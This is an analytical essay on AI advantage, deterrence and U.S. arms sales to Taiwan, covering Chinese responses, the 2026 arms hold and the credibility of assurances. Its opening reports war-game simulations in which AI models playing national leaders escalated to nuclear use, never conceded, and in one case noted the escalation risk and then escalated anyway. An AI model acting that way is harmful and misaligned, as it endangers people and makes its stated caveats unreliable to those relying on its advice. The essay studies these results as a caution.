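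The advice could also be overconfident. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by stronger ones. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

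The models' predictions were often good, but some failed badly when a crisis had a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons for fear of Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign that same turn, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out nuclear war.

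Each model was ahead, treated its opponent's restraint as weakness and expected the opponent to see that resistance was hopeless. Van Evera describes the same errors in human leaders. Recognizing the danger did not always help. In one game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn. A list of caveats from an AI adviser is therefore poor evidence that its recommendation takes them into account.

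The models were also very aggressive. In every game, at least one side threatened to use nuclear weapons, and Claude, the most successful player, used tactical ones in 86 percent of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

An earlier study had similar results. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario's framing easily swayed the models. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence of a problem to test for than of how current systems would behave.

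None of these simulations can show how likely a government is to start a war. The models in Payne's games had no voters, generals or allies to argue with them, and no cities at risk. Khrushchev gave in to pressure and took his missiles out of Cuba in 1962, but Payne's models never made that kind of concession. The games also gave the models complete control, whereas a president could ignore an AI system's advice. To learn how such advice affects decisions, researchers would have to put officials through the same simulated crisis with and without it, then compare the risks they took and how well they predicted their opponents' moves.

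### When better AI would make leaders more realistic

Better AI could also correct these errors. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems may be less prone than people to the emotions and mental limits that cause miscalculation. Friedman's results suggest that even a simple tool could help. A program that tracked how often an official's "90 percent" judgments came true could lower the next one to 60 percent, and this kind of adjustment would have made almost every official he studied more accurate. A more advanced system could compare several explanations of a Chinese troop movement, where a tired analyst might stop at the first plausible one.

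This works only if someone tests the system's forecasts against what happens. Testing is easy for questions that come up often, such as whether China will send more than fifty aircraft near Taiwan next week, but much harder for the question a president most needs answered, whether Beijing would fight over a new Taiwanese constitution. An excellent record on aircraft could easily make leaders trust the system's forecasts about war too, even though it is little evidence that those forecasts are accurate.

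The president must also be willing to hear that the lead is smaller than he has claimed. Officials could run the system until it gave the answer he wanted, or leave out forecasts he would dislike. This would be harder if a separate office recorded every forecast before a decision and later shared the forecasts' accuracy scores with people who have clearance.

Even a perfect forecast might not prevent a war if only Washington had it. Beijing would have no reason to believe an American account of the odds, since Washington would want to sound strong whatever they were. Chinese leaders could still overrate their chances and refuse terms they would have accepted had they known the real balance of power. American officials could show them some of the evidence, for example by letting China watch an exercise in which drones found and sank a target fleet. But the exercise would also help Chinese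 engineers work out how to defeat the drones.

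## Arms sales and official contacts: when support for Taiwan deters and when it provokes

An American president who overrated AI could start a war only if he acted on that mistake. He could do so in ways Washington already uses, such as selling Taiwan missiles, sending it trainers and senior visitors, and changing how American officials talk about independence. Such a move provokes Beijing if it leaves Chinese leaders with more reason to use force than before, and deters them if it leaves them with less.

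### How support can deter and provoke at once

Jervis also argued that a threat that deters one kind of opponent can provoke another. A stronger defence makes an attack less attractive to an aggressor who wants to take something he doesn't have. But a state that thinks it is defending what it already owns may see the same defence as preparation to take that away, and become more afraid of waiting.

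Beijing does not govern Taiwan and would have to attack to do so. But Chinese leaders regard the island as their territory, so they see permanent separation as a loss, and people often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

American support therefore affects how Beijing values both war and peace. Suppose Chinese leaders value continued peace at 0 and a war at −20. They prefer peace by a margin of 20, so they hold back. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the table.

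| Situation | Value of peace to Beijing | Value of war to Beijing | Margin for peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Anti-ship missiles announced but not delivered | −5 | −20 | 15 |
| Anti-ship missiles in place | −5 | −35 | 30 |
| Washington recognizes Taiwan as a state | −25 | −20 | −5 |
| AI lead, no new moves | 0 | −40 | 40 |
| AI lead, and Washington recognizes Taiwan | −25 | −40 | 15 |

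Missiles sold to Taiwan deter an attack once they are in place, because they make war much less attractive to Beijing and peace only slightly less attractive. Until they arrive, the sale annoys Beijing without protecting Taiwan. Chinese leaders who expected to fight eventually would also have a reason to attack before delivery.

The last row illustrates the boldness argument. With an AI lead, Washington can recognize Taiwan and Beijing still prefers peace, but the margin falls to 15, below where it started, so a smaller shock than before would be enough to cause a war. A president could still point to the continued peace as proof that he had been right.

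### Telling a deterrent from a provocation

Nobody can look up these values, so officials have to judge a move by what they can see. It helps to ask whether the move makes Taiwan harder to conquer, whether it treats Taiwan as a state, and whether Washington could reverse it if Beijing offered something in return.

| Move | Makes Taiwan harder to conquer? | Treats Taiwan as a state? | Reversible? |
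|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missiles, mines, air defences | Yes | No | Until delivery |
| Missiles that can reach the mainland | Yes, but they could also strike first | No | Until delivery |
| AI-enabled drones | Yes, if they work under jamming | No | Partly, through software |
| American trainers | Somewhat | Slightly | Within days |
| Visits by senior officials | No | Yes | No, though they end |
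| Saying the United States "opposes" independence | No | No | At any time |

The question about statehood probably matters most. In *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity*, the American China specialist Swaine (2025) argues that if Washington backed Taiwan's permanent separation, Beijing would have to use force despite the enormous damage to itself. He thinks the United States has weakened its One China policy but has not yet backed permanent separation.

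**Weapons against a landing.** An invading army would have to cross the strait by ship, and some of the weapons Taiwan has ordered are useful for little except stopping it. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) lists a $2.37 billion coastal defence system with 400 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, along with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and 14 minelaying vehicles. Swaine would send Taiwan many more anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. Jennifer Kavanagh, who wrote the Brookings paper on staying out of a war, would also keep selling Taiwan defensive weapons. Both want Washington to rule out fighting for the island and worry about provoking China, so their support is good evidence that these weapons are among the safer ones to sell.

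Beijing objects even to defensive weapons. If China could not invade Taiwan, Taipei could declare independence with less fear, so even a minefield can look to Chinese leaders like protection for secession. Washington can weaken that objection by making clear that supplying the weapons does not mean it supports independence.

The arms package that Washington announced in December 2025 included ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of about 300 kilometres, enough to hit ports and airfields on the Chinese side of the strait. Taiwan could use it against an invasion fleet still loading, but could also fire first, which gives China a reason to destroy the launchers early in a crisis. The same trucks launch shorter-range rockets at ships and beaches, so Chinese officers could not tell from a satellite photograph which kind a truck was carrying. Kavanagh also worries about America's own long-range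 missiles in the region. She calls the Typhon launcher "provocative" and suggests that Beijing might hold fewer exercises near Taiwan if Washington removed its intermediate-range missiles from Japan and the Philippines.

An American lead in AI would probably reach Taiwan's forces first through AI-enabled drones. In August 2026 Taiwan's defence ministry signed a deal to buy 1,554 ALTIUS-700M loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it, and 478 ALTIUS-600 surveillance drones. Together they cost about $1.1 billion. Such drones could make a Chinese landing much harder without implying anything about Taiwan's legal status.

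Washington could withhold software updates for drones from a Taiwanese government that ignored its advice, which makes a drone sale easier to reverse than a missile sale. But an update could also let the same drones choose their own targets or work in larger swarms, with no change visible to Beijing. Chinese planners might then assume that every drone on the island has these abilities. This is an extrapolation, since no one has yet tested how Beijing reacts to a software update.

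Taiwan's recent experience with drones has been less impressive. O'Connor and colleagues relay Taiwanese press reports that several Switchblade loitering munitions crashed in training in August after losing signal. An earlier batch of ALTIUS drones reached Taiwan in March without chargers, because the chargers used Chinese components. Neither problem is much evidence about the quality of American AI, but an American lead in AI does not help Taiwan if it cannot charge the drones. Swaine adds that China's drones are at least as good as America's and that China has other ways to counter an American drone attack. He sees little evidence that any new technology will restore the old American advantage. He was writing in September 2025, so he could not take account of the AI models of 2026, though those models have not been tested in a war with China.

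Kavanagh counts 500 American military trainers on Taiwan. They improve its army a little, and Washington could fly them home within days. They also serve as a tripwire, since a Chinese attack that killed some of them could bring the United States into the war. That makes an attack riskier for Beijing, but it also makes staying out harder for Washington if Taipei was to blame. The trainers also bear on the 1979 agreement to establish diplomatic relations, for which Beijing required the United States to withdraw its forces from Taiwan. Kavanagh favors training Taiwanese soldiers in the United States instead.

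A visit by a senior American official does nothing to stop an invasion and mainly signals that Taiwan deserves to be treated as a country. It can still reassure people in Taiwan, who might otherwise fear abandonment. Swaine would limit contacts to unofficial channels. Publicity can also turn practical help into a symbol without making it more useful. In the summer of 2026, the American office in Taipei posted a photograph of joint patrols by the American and Taiwanese coast guards. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) describes the post as a rare public acknowledgement of such cooperation.

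In February 2025 the State Department removed from its website a statement that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, and Beijing demanded that it correct the "mistake". Saying that Washington *opposes* independence would please Beijing without reducing Taiwan's supply of weapons. Kavanagh would offer this in exchange for a serious Chinese effort at dialogue with Taipei. Swaine would have the president declare, without waiting for a deal, that the United States opposes any unilateral move to independence. But the next president could easily drop the wording.

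### What Beijing has done in response

For about thirty years, Beijing reacted more strongly to moves that treated Taiwan as a state than to weapons sales, which is what we would expect if these tests are valid.

| Date | Move | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | United States agrees to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters | Withdrew from arms control talks |
| June 1995 | Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, speaks at Cornell University | Missile tests near Taiwan from July |
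| April 1997 | Newt Gingrich, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taipei | Protested |
| January 2010 | $6.4 billion arms package | Suspended military exchanges and threatened sanctions on American companies |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visits Taipei | Large exercises, ballistic missiles, suspended military and climate talks |
| April 2023 | President Tsai meets Pelosi's successor in California | Three days of exercises |
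| December 2025 | $11 billion arms package | Sanctions on 20 companies and 10 executives, then two days of exercises |

The F-16 sale did far more for Taiwan's defence than Lee's speech at his old university, but China fired missiles only in response to the speech. After Pelosi spent less than a day in Taipei, China held exercises on every side of the island and, by Taiwan's count, fired 11 ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters, some of them over the island.

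Gingrich's visit does not fit the pattern, since he held the same office as Pelosi and Beijing did little more than complain. China's navy and air force were much weaker in 1997. According to RAND figures that Swaine cites, American forces had the advantage in 1996 in seven of nine kinds of operation relevant to a war over Taiwan, and in only three by 2017. Beijing also may not yet have seen such visits as part of a trend. Either way, whether an act provokes Beijing depends on more than the act itself. China was weaker still in 1995 and fired missiles anyway, which counts against reading the two visits as evidence that a weaker China only complains and that an AI lead could make visits safer again by restoring the old balance.

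In December 2025 China departed from its past responses to arms sales by holding large military exercises soon after one was announced. Washington announced the sale on 17 December, and the exercises, which Beijing called Justice Mission 2025, began on the 29th. Taiwan counted 130 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours, and Chinese forces fired rockets into waters near the island. Kuo, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *How to Ensure that $11 Billion in Potential Arms Sales Would Actually Help Taiwan*, judge that the announcement probably contributed to Beijing's decision to hold the exercises.

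The sale was probably not the only cause of the exercise. In November Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, had suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force, and Lai had proposed his special defence budget. An exercise of that size also takes time to plan, so the armed forces may have had it ready and waited for an occasion. Responsible Statecraft's *New weapons to Taiwan* blames the timing and publicity of the sale more than the weapons. The announcement came during a trade truce, soon after a friendly meeting between Trump and Xi, and the long-range missiles surprised Chinese officials.

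Much of the package does pass the defensive test. Taiwan Security Monitor, the George Mason University research project that O'Connor and colleagues work for, classes five of the package's eight sales, worth about $6.9 billion, as asymmetric weapons, which help a weaker force resist a stronger one. Raymond Kuo of RAND thinks the package's artillery and anti-tank weapons would be good at destroying a Chinese force that had landed. But the largest item, at $4.05 billion, was the rocket artillery that can also fire ATACMS.

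### Signals, new habits or preparations for war

Most of China's responses looked like signals. Beijing restored military exchanges about a year after the 2010 sale, and it ended its 2023 and 2025 exercises within days. Its sanctions cost American arms makers little because those companies sell almost nothing to China's military. A government about to attack would have had little reason to announce when its exercises would end.

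Pelosi's visit in August 2022 led Chinese aircraft to start routinely crossing the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait that they had rarely crossed before. Washington could not reverse this change by avoiding another visit by a House speaker.

Pelosi's visit does not explain the whole rise in Chinese pressure. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 flights by Chinese military aircraft into its air defence identification zone in 2020, 970 in 2021, 1,700 in 2022 and more than 3,000 in 2024. The number had already more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, before she arrived. Her visit may therefore have given Beijing an occasion to do sooner what it would have done anyway.

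None of these responses led directly to war, and China has not seized an island or stopped commercial shipping. But practising a blockade makes Chinese forces better at carrying one out. When Chinese ships and aircraft are near Taiwan every day, Taipei also has less warning if an exercise turns out to be a real attack. The exercises could therefore make a later war easier to start, even if Beijing means them only as messages.

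### The package that Washington held back

In January 2026 Congress informally cleared a second, larger package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion. It includes missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons. The White House then had to notify Congress formally before the sale could go ahead, and it did not.

When Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, Xi warned that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington mishandled Taiwan (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan to avoid 'great turbulence'*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that he had not decided whether to approve the US$14 billion arms package for Taiwan (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*, 2026). He also called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip". In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in Congress, expected Trump to submit the package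 soon (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026), but Trump did not submit it.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 September. Twelve days earlier, the Japanese news agency Kyodo had reported that Beijing was threatening to cancel the summit if Trump approved new arms for Taiwan. At the meeting, Trump described sales to Taiwan as routine and asked Xi whether China would like to buy American weapons too. In *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, Finley (2026) calls the offer unusual.

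Xi and Trump met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Trump kept to the traditional American wording and did not say that the United States *opposes* independence. The White House was still holding the arms package that day. With another meeting due at the G20 summit in December, O'Connor and colleagues did not expect the package to move forward before early 2027.

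Other support continued. The $11 billion package went ahead, and in October Taiwan received the first two of 66 new F-16s. Taiwan was still waiting for $30.16 billion of weapons covered by earlier notifications to Congress.

### Whether holding the weapons makes war less likely

Glaser and Noah Munk make the best case against the hold in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. They argue that Beijing sees the hold as proof that it has a say in when Taiwan gets American weapons, and that the delay slows Taiwan's defences and makes American allies doubt Washington. Although the hold is meant to avoid provoking China, they also expect that the longer it lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. Chinese leaders may come to treat a year without new sales as normal and see the next sale as a loss. Glaser and Munk want Trump to resume notifications quickly, starting with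 a small group of weapons.

Doshi, in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*, goes further, arguing that the pause will embolden China and weaken deterrence. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration’s Taiwan Arms Freeze Is a Gift*, similarly says that it invites aggression. That China had not attacked by late November proves little, because a missile that Trump approved in January would not have reached Taiwan by then. The pause will do most of its military harm later, when the missing weapons would have arrived.

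Kavanagh and Swaine favour a smaller American commitment to Taiwan, but neither recommends a policy like the hold. Both would give up the possibility of fighting for Taiwan and keep helping it defend itself, whereas Trump has kept that possibility open and delayed air defences. Kavanagh would even consider giving Taiwan priority in the production queue. Brookings offers some support for caution, since Kavanagh expects Beijing to be more patient if Washington steps back. She admits that China might instead seize its chance, or that a frightened Taiwan might seek nuclear weapons, and says it is hard to know whether retrenchment would make war more or less likely.

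Responsible Statecraft suggests a compromise in which Washington would publish less about each sale, avoid announcing sales at tense moments and approve only what Taiwan's legislature had already paid for. Chinese spies would probably learn what was in a package anyway, so the sale would still deter Beijing, but Beijing would be under less pressure to retaliate in public. However, voters in both countries would know less about what their governments were doing.

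Taiwan has since partly addressed the point about money. In May 2026 its legislature set a ceiling of NT$780 billion, about $25 billion, for buying American weapons, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Abrams Delivered*. That was about 60 percent of what Lai had asked for. The December package uses NT$300 billion, leaving NT$480 billion, or roughly $15 billion, which is slightly more than the price of the package Trump is holding. The legislature still has to appropriate the money.

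### What 2026 says about boldness

American companies had the best AI models throughout 2026, and Trump boasted of the American lead. If confidence in AI strongly encouraged Washington to take risks over Taiwan, we would expect him to have been more willing to send weapons and less worried about Xi's reaction. Instead, he held back the largest arms package ever proposed for Taiwan and kept to the usual wording on independence.

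The president's decision to hold the arms package is only weak evidence against the argument that an AI lead makes Washington bolder. Eleven months before the Shenzhen meeting, he had announced $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan, and American companies were ahead in AI then too. Because the lead was there on both occasions, it can't explain why he approved one package and held the other.

The war with Iran may explain part of the difference. The Taiwanese defence analyst Kuo Yu-jen told ABC News that the delays were due to limited production and American forces' use of some of the same missiles, not politics. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Washington was weighing Taiwan's requests against its own stocks. But notifying Congress of a sale does not reduce American stocks. O'Connor and colleagues record that in October the administration notified Congress of sales of 2,020 Javelin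 anti-tank missiles to Egypt and 500 Patriot interceptors to Ukraine. Shortages therefore explain late deliveries to Taiwan better than they explain why Trump had not begun the formal process.

Trade and summits probably explain more. Trump wanted agreements with Xi and said openly that the weapons were something to bargain with. Earlier presidents had similar reasons. Glaser and Munk count three previous interruptions in arms sales, in 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15, and say that worries about cooperation with Beijing often caused them. American forces had a larger advantage over China's during the first two than in 2026, so military superiority has not reliably made Washington more willing to sell weapons to Taiwan.

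Trump could have been confident in American AI and still imposed the hold. A president who believed that AI could defeat an invasion might think Taiwan could wait for its missiles, and trade them for something he wanted more. The American lead in 2026 was also mostly in models, and no one had shown that it would decide a war in the strait. The events of that year therefore don't show how a president would behave if he had good reason to think the lead would be decisive.

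One year should only slightly change anyone's view of whether confidence in AI emboldens presidents. Suppose that, given a war in Iran and Trump's wish to protect a trade truce, the chance of a hold like this was 60 percent if such confidence does not embolden presidents and 40 percent if it does. Someone who began by putting the chance that it does at 50 percent should now put it at 40 percent. The inputs are guesses, but any plausible ones would give a modest change, because Trump had so many other reasons to wait.

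If Trump or his successor releases the package in 2027, that will not be strong evidence for the boldness argument either, since earlier pauses also ended. The evidence would be stronger if a president approved something his predecessors had refused, such as a secretary of state's visit to Taipei, and his advisers' records showed that they expected American AI to keep China from responding.

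## Assurance: why a stronger America would find its promises of restraint harder to believe

An American president could alarm Beijing without changing Taiwan's weapons or legal status if Chinese leaders expect that he, a successor or a Taiwanese president will later use an American lead in AI.

Schelling explained why a threat can fail if its target expects to be punished either way. A guard who tells an intruder "one more step and I shoot" also implies that he will not shoot if the intruder stops. An intruder who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop. The guard's implied promise is an assurance, a promise not to impose a threatened penalty if the other side complies.

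If Beijing refrains from attacking Taiwan, American forces holding their fire in return gives Chinese leaders little reward, because their greatest fear about peace is losing Taiwan for good. A useful assurance therefore has to cover Taiwan's status as well as American weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in the Taiwan Strait* (2023) warns that displays of American resolve can backfire by strengthening Chinese suspicions that Washington really wants permanent separation.

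### Why Beijing might attack before the lead matures

Suppose a war this year would do Beijing 20 units of harm, a war after American AI had matured would do 40, and the permanent loss of Taiwan would do 50. If Washington or Taipei later tried to make the separation permanent, Beijing would still fight, since 40 is less than 50. Let *q* be the probability Chinese leaders assign to such an attempt. The expected harm from waiting is then 40 · *q*, and the harm from attacking now is 20, so they do better to attack now if *q* is above 50 percent, even though neither Washington nor Taipei has done anything yet.

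The numbers are invented, but they show what would weaken the motive.

| | Cost of war now | Cost of war later | Chance that the lead arrives | Beijing attacks early if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 100% | 50% |
| War now is more costly | 30 | 40 | 100% | 75% |
| Beijing doubts the lead | 20 | 40 | 60% | 83% |
| Beijing trusts its nuclear forces | 20 | 25 | 100% | 80% |

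The danger comes from how much worse Beijing's prospects are about to get. If the American lead had already matured, Beijing's prospects in a war would be no better today than next year, so it would gain nothing by attacking sooner. Weapons in place on Taiwan before the lead matures make an early attack less attractive, which is another reason slow arms deliveries matter.

The military value of an AI lead should be in considerable doubt, since nobody has shown that better models would decide a war in the strait. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The first doubt is less of a safeguard for Taiwan, because Washington would only need to be fairly sure of sinking an invasion fleet to protect a Taiwanese declaration of independence,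 and that takes far less than world domination.

If Beijing were confident in its own nuclear forces, it could wait, because it would expect to be able to threaten the United States later too. Washington would know this and might be less tempted to support a declaration, which would also lower *q*.

### An experiment on power and promises

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe. An opponent takes a stronger state's threats seriously because that state is more likely to win a war. For the same reason, the stronger state can make another demand after getting what it first asked for.

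They think a reputation for restraint can make up for this. A state earns one by keeping its bargains and not pressing for more after an opponent has given way. Such a record suggests that the state's aims are limited, and gives it a reputation to lose if it cheats. The theory does not predict whether more power makes an opponent more likely to give in, because that depends on whether the extra fear outweighs the lost trust.

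In March 2018 they tested these ideas on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to the American president in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited chain that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refuses, China will try to push American patrols out of nearby waters. The fictional Chinese president adds that he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

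The researchers randomly varied what respondents read about China's power and its record of keeping agreements. Some read that American forces were superior in the region and would win a war there, and others read the same about Chinese forces. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another island chain, while others read that it had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

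Respondents estimated how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so anyway if Washington agreed. The researchers scored both answers from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more belief in China's threat on the first question and in its promise on the second. Respondents also chose among four replies to China, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died.

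| | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of a Chinese record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (0 to 4) | +0.40 | −0.01, no clear effect |
| Belief in China's promise (0 to 4) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four steps) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made people trust China's promise slightly less. Average belief fell from 1.99 to about 1.81, and superiority accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation between respondents. In their supplement, Cebul and colleagues apply a strict correction for running several tests. The effect then just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though it meets the standard once they control for age, party and other characteristics.

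Respondents in the experiment who faced a stronger China were nonetheless more willing to give in, because their belief in China's threat rose about twice as much as their belief in its promise fell. The researchers estimate that the loss of trust made people somewhat more willing to resist, but that the added fear outweighed this effect. If Chinese leaders reacted the same way, an American lead would help to keep the peace even though it made American promises less believable.

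Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could reduce trust more than it adds fear if the opponent already believed the threat. Their typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more convincing. If China already expected the United States to intervene over Taiwan, an American AI lead would do less to convince it that America would fight, but could still weaken its trust in American promises of restraint. But Trump has said that only he knows whether he would defend Taiwan, so a lead might still make China considerably more afraid.

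### From American respondents to Chinese leaders

Those respondents were ordinary Americans judging a promise from China, so they may be a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would judge a promise from America. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to react in the same direction, though perhaps more or less strongly. As a partial check, they repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree.

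In that group, Chinese superiority lowered belief in the promise by 0.27 points, compared with 0.18 in the full sample, and had no clear effect on willingness to resist. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by 0.49 points. These figures fit the idea that people who think further ahead worry more about later demands. But with so few respondents, the differences from the full sample could easily be due to chance, and middle-aged American graduates are not very similar to members of China's Politburo.

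The stakes were also much lower than they would be over Taiwan. Respondents could end the crisis by giving up some uninhabited islands that an ally claimed. Chinese leaders consider Taiwan part of their own country, so they may need much stronger evidence before they trust a promise.

Chinese leaders can also judge the United States by decades of its conduct, some of which is reassuring. The United States had a much larger military advantage around Taiwan in 1996 than it has had recently, yet it neither recognized the island as a state nor revived the defence treaty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, observes that a state's behaviour at the peak of its power, when others constrained it least, has probably shown what it wants. By that standard, American behaviour in the 1990s is good evidence of restraint, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which Taiwan's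 factories supply the chips for American AI and Washington has more to gain from keeping the island out of China's control.

A state whose power is growing has a harder time convincing others that it will show restraint. As Yoder explains, even a hostile government would behave well until it became strong enough to do as it liked, so its good behaviour before then proves little. American observers had trouble judging China's intentions for this reason in the early 2000s, and Chinese observers would have the same trouble with the United States if American AI were improving quickly.

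### When giving in brings no safety

American threats have a poor record for such a strong country. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) cites counts that put their success rate at 18, 29 or 31 percent. He attributes many of the failures to what he calls the assurance dilemma (see also Pauly 2024), in which the steps that make a threat more convincing tend to make the promise not to harm a target that complies less convincing. He finds that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as such assurances.

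His main cases are attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes:

- **South Africa** resisted pressure in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb.
- **Iraq** destroyed its programme after the 1991 Gulf War but never came completely clean. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.
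- **Libya** gave up its programme in 2003, after American and British negotiators had worked hard to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not disarm him and then attack.
- **Iran** accepted limits in 2015, after the Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy.

Washington later damaged its record in the two successful cases. American and British air power helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011, and the United States withdrew from the agreement with Iran. A Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that American promises last only until circumstances or presidents change.

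Threats sometimes work without much assurance. Pauly finds that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 because of the military threat after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to assure it. But Iran gave up only part of the programme and moved the rest underground.

These cases probably overstate how hard it would be for Washington to reassure Beijing. The United States demanded that each government give something up, and Pauly notes that assurance is usually easier when a state only wants its opponent to refrain from acting. China can also retaliate in ways that Iraq and Libya could not.

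Two of Pauly's explanations still fit Taiwan well. First, a government has less reason to give way on one issue if it expects to be punished over another. If Beijing thought that Washington would use its AI lead to put pressure on the Chinese economy anyway, it would gain less from restraint over Taiwan. Second, the state making the promise may not control everyone who could break it. Taipei could change its constitution against American advice, Congress could press for closer ties with the island, and voters could elect a different president.

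China's entry into the Korean War is a closer parallel, because Mao was the one doubting American promises. On 7 October 1950, American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. In a 1992 article that Cebul and colleagues cite, the political scientist Thomas Christensen argued that the crossing convinced Mao of America's aggressive intent and led him to dismiss its later promises of restraint. Once Mao thought war with the United States was inevitable, he had little to gain by staying out of Korea.

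Mao could also judge American promises by a recent one about Taiwan. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would not get involved in China's civil war or give military aid to the Nationalists on the island, but less than six months later he sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait.

Korea supports only part of the argument. China had been massing troops near the border since the summer, so Mao may have been leaning towards war before the crossing. American forces had also advanced, so the case is better evidence that a bold move can make later promises hard to believe than that superiority alone would.

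### Would assurances work on Xi?

Christensen later joined Bonnie Glaser and Jessica Chen Weiss in applying the same reasoning to Taiwan. Their *Foreign Affairs* article, *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (Glaser, Weiss and Christensen, 2023), called for stronger Taiwanese and American defences, together with credible assurances to Beijing that these would not become cover for independence. In a newspaper article that autumn, quoted by the Taipei Times (2023), Glaser had suggested that Washington say it would not support the island's independence or return to the old defence treaty as long as China did not use force against Taiwan.

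Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?*, agree that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, but they think Beijing should be the one to give them. They argue that China wants political control of Taiwan, so the two are not in a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps frighten another that also wants only to be safe. In their view, concessions would invite China to ask for more. They add that Washington tried decades of engagement from the 1990s on and got a stronger and more aggressive China. They warn that assurances Beijing does not return "can quickly become concessions". They would respond to Chinese pressure with steps that include closer military coordination with Taiwan.

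Glaser and her co-authors answered that they wanted Washington to make its long-standing positions more believable, not to make concessions. They argued that even a state that threatens to change the status quo by force can attack out of fear, and that new weapons will deter it less if it thinks the weapons are meant to protect a declaration of independence. They added that Japan, the Philippines and South Korea will be less willing to give American forces the access they need if Washington or Taipei appears to be causing the trouble.

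The two groups disagree about whether Beijing would leave Taiwan alone if it were confident that the island would never become formally independent. The Asan Forum's *Deterrence, Assurance and China's Agency in its Taiwan Policy* accepts that assurance can work if crossing Beijing's red lines is the only possible cause of war, but doubts that it is, because Xi has made taking Taiwan part of a national mission that he wants to complete by 2049. It also warns that promising full respect for Beijing's "one China" principle could encourage Beijing to push harder.

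Xi's private remarks give this view some support. The China Books Review (2024) relays an American official's account of a summit at which Joe Biden spoke of keeping the peace. Xi replied that peace was all well and good, but that "at some point we need to move toward resolution". He seems to want more than the status quo. But he named no date, and a leader who is bargaining has reason to sound impatient. A deadline of 2049 would also leave more than twenty years in which fear could lead to war before ambition did. Templeman finds little evidence of a shift towards compelling unification, which also counts against this view.

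An AI lead makes this disagreement more important. If Kuo and colleagues are right about Xi, a growing American lead could give him a deadline much earlier than 2049, because he would expect to lose his chance of taking the island. A promise not to support independence would hardly help, since he would want Taiwan itself. Before its lead matured, Washington would have to make war too damaging for him to choose. If Glaser and colleagues are right, a believable promise could remove much of the reason to attack early, but the American lead would make that promise both necessary and harder to believe.

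### Promises that could outlast a president

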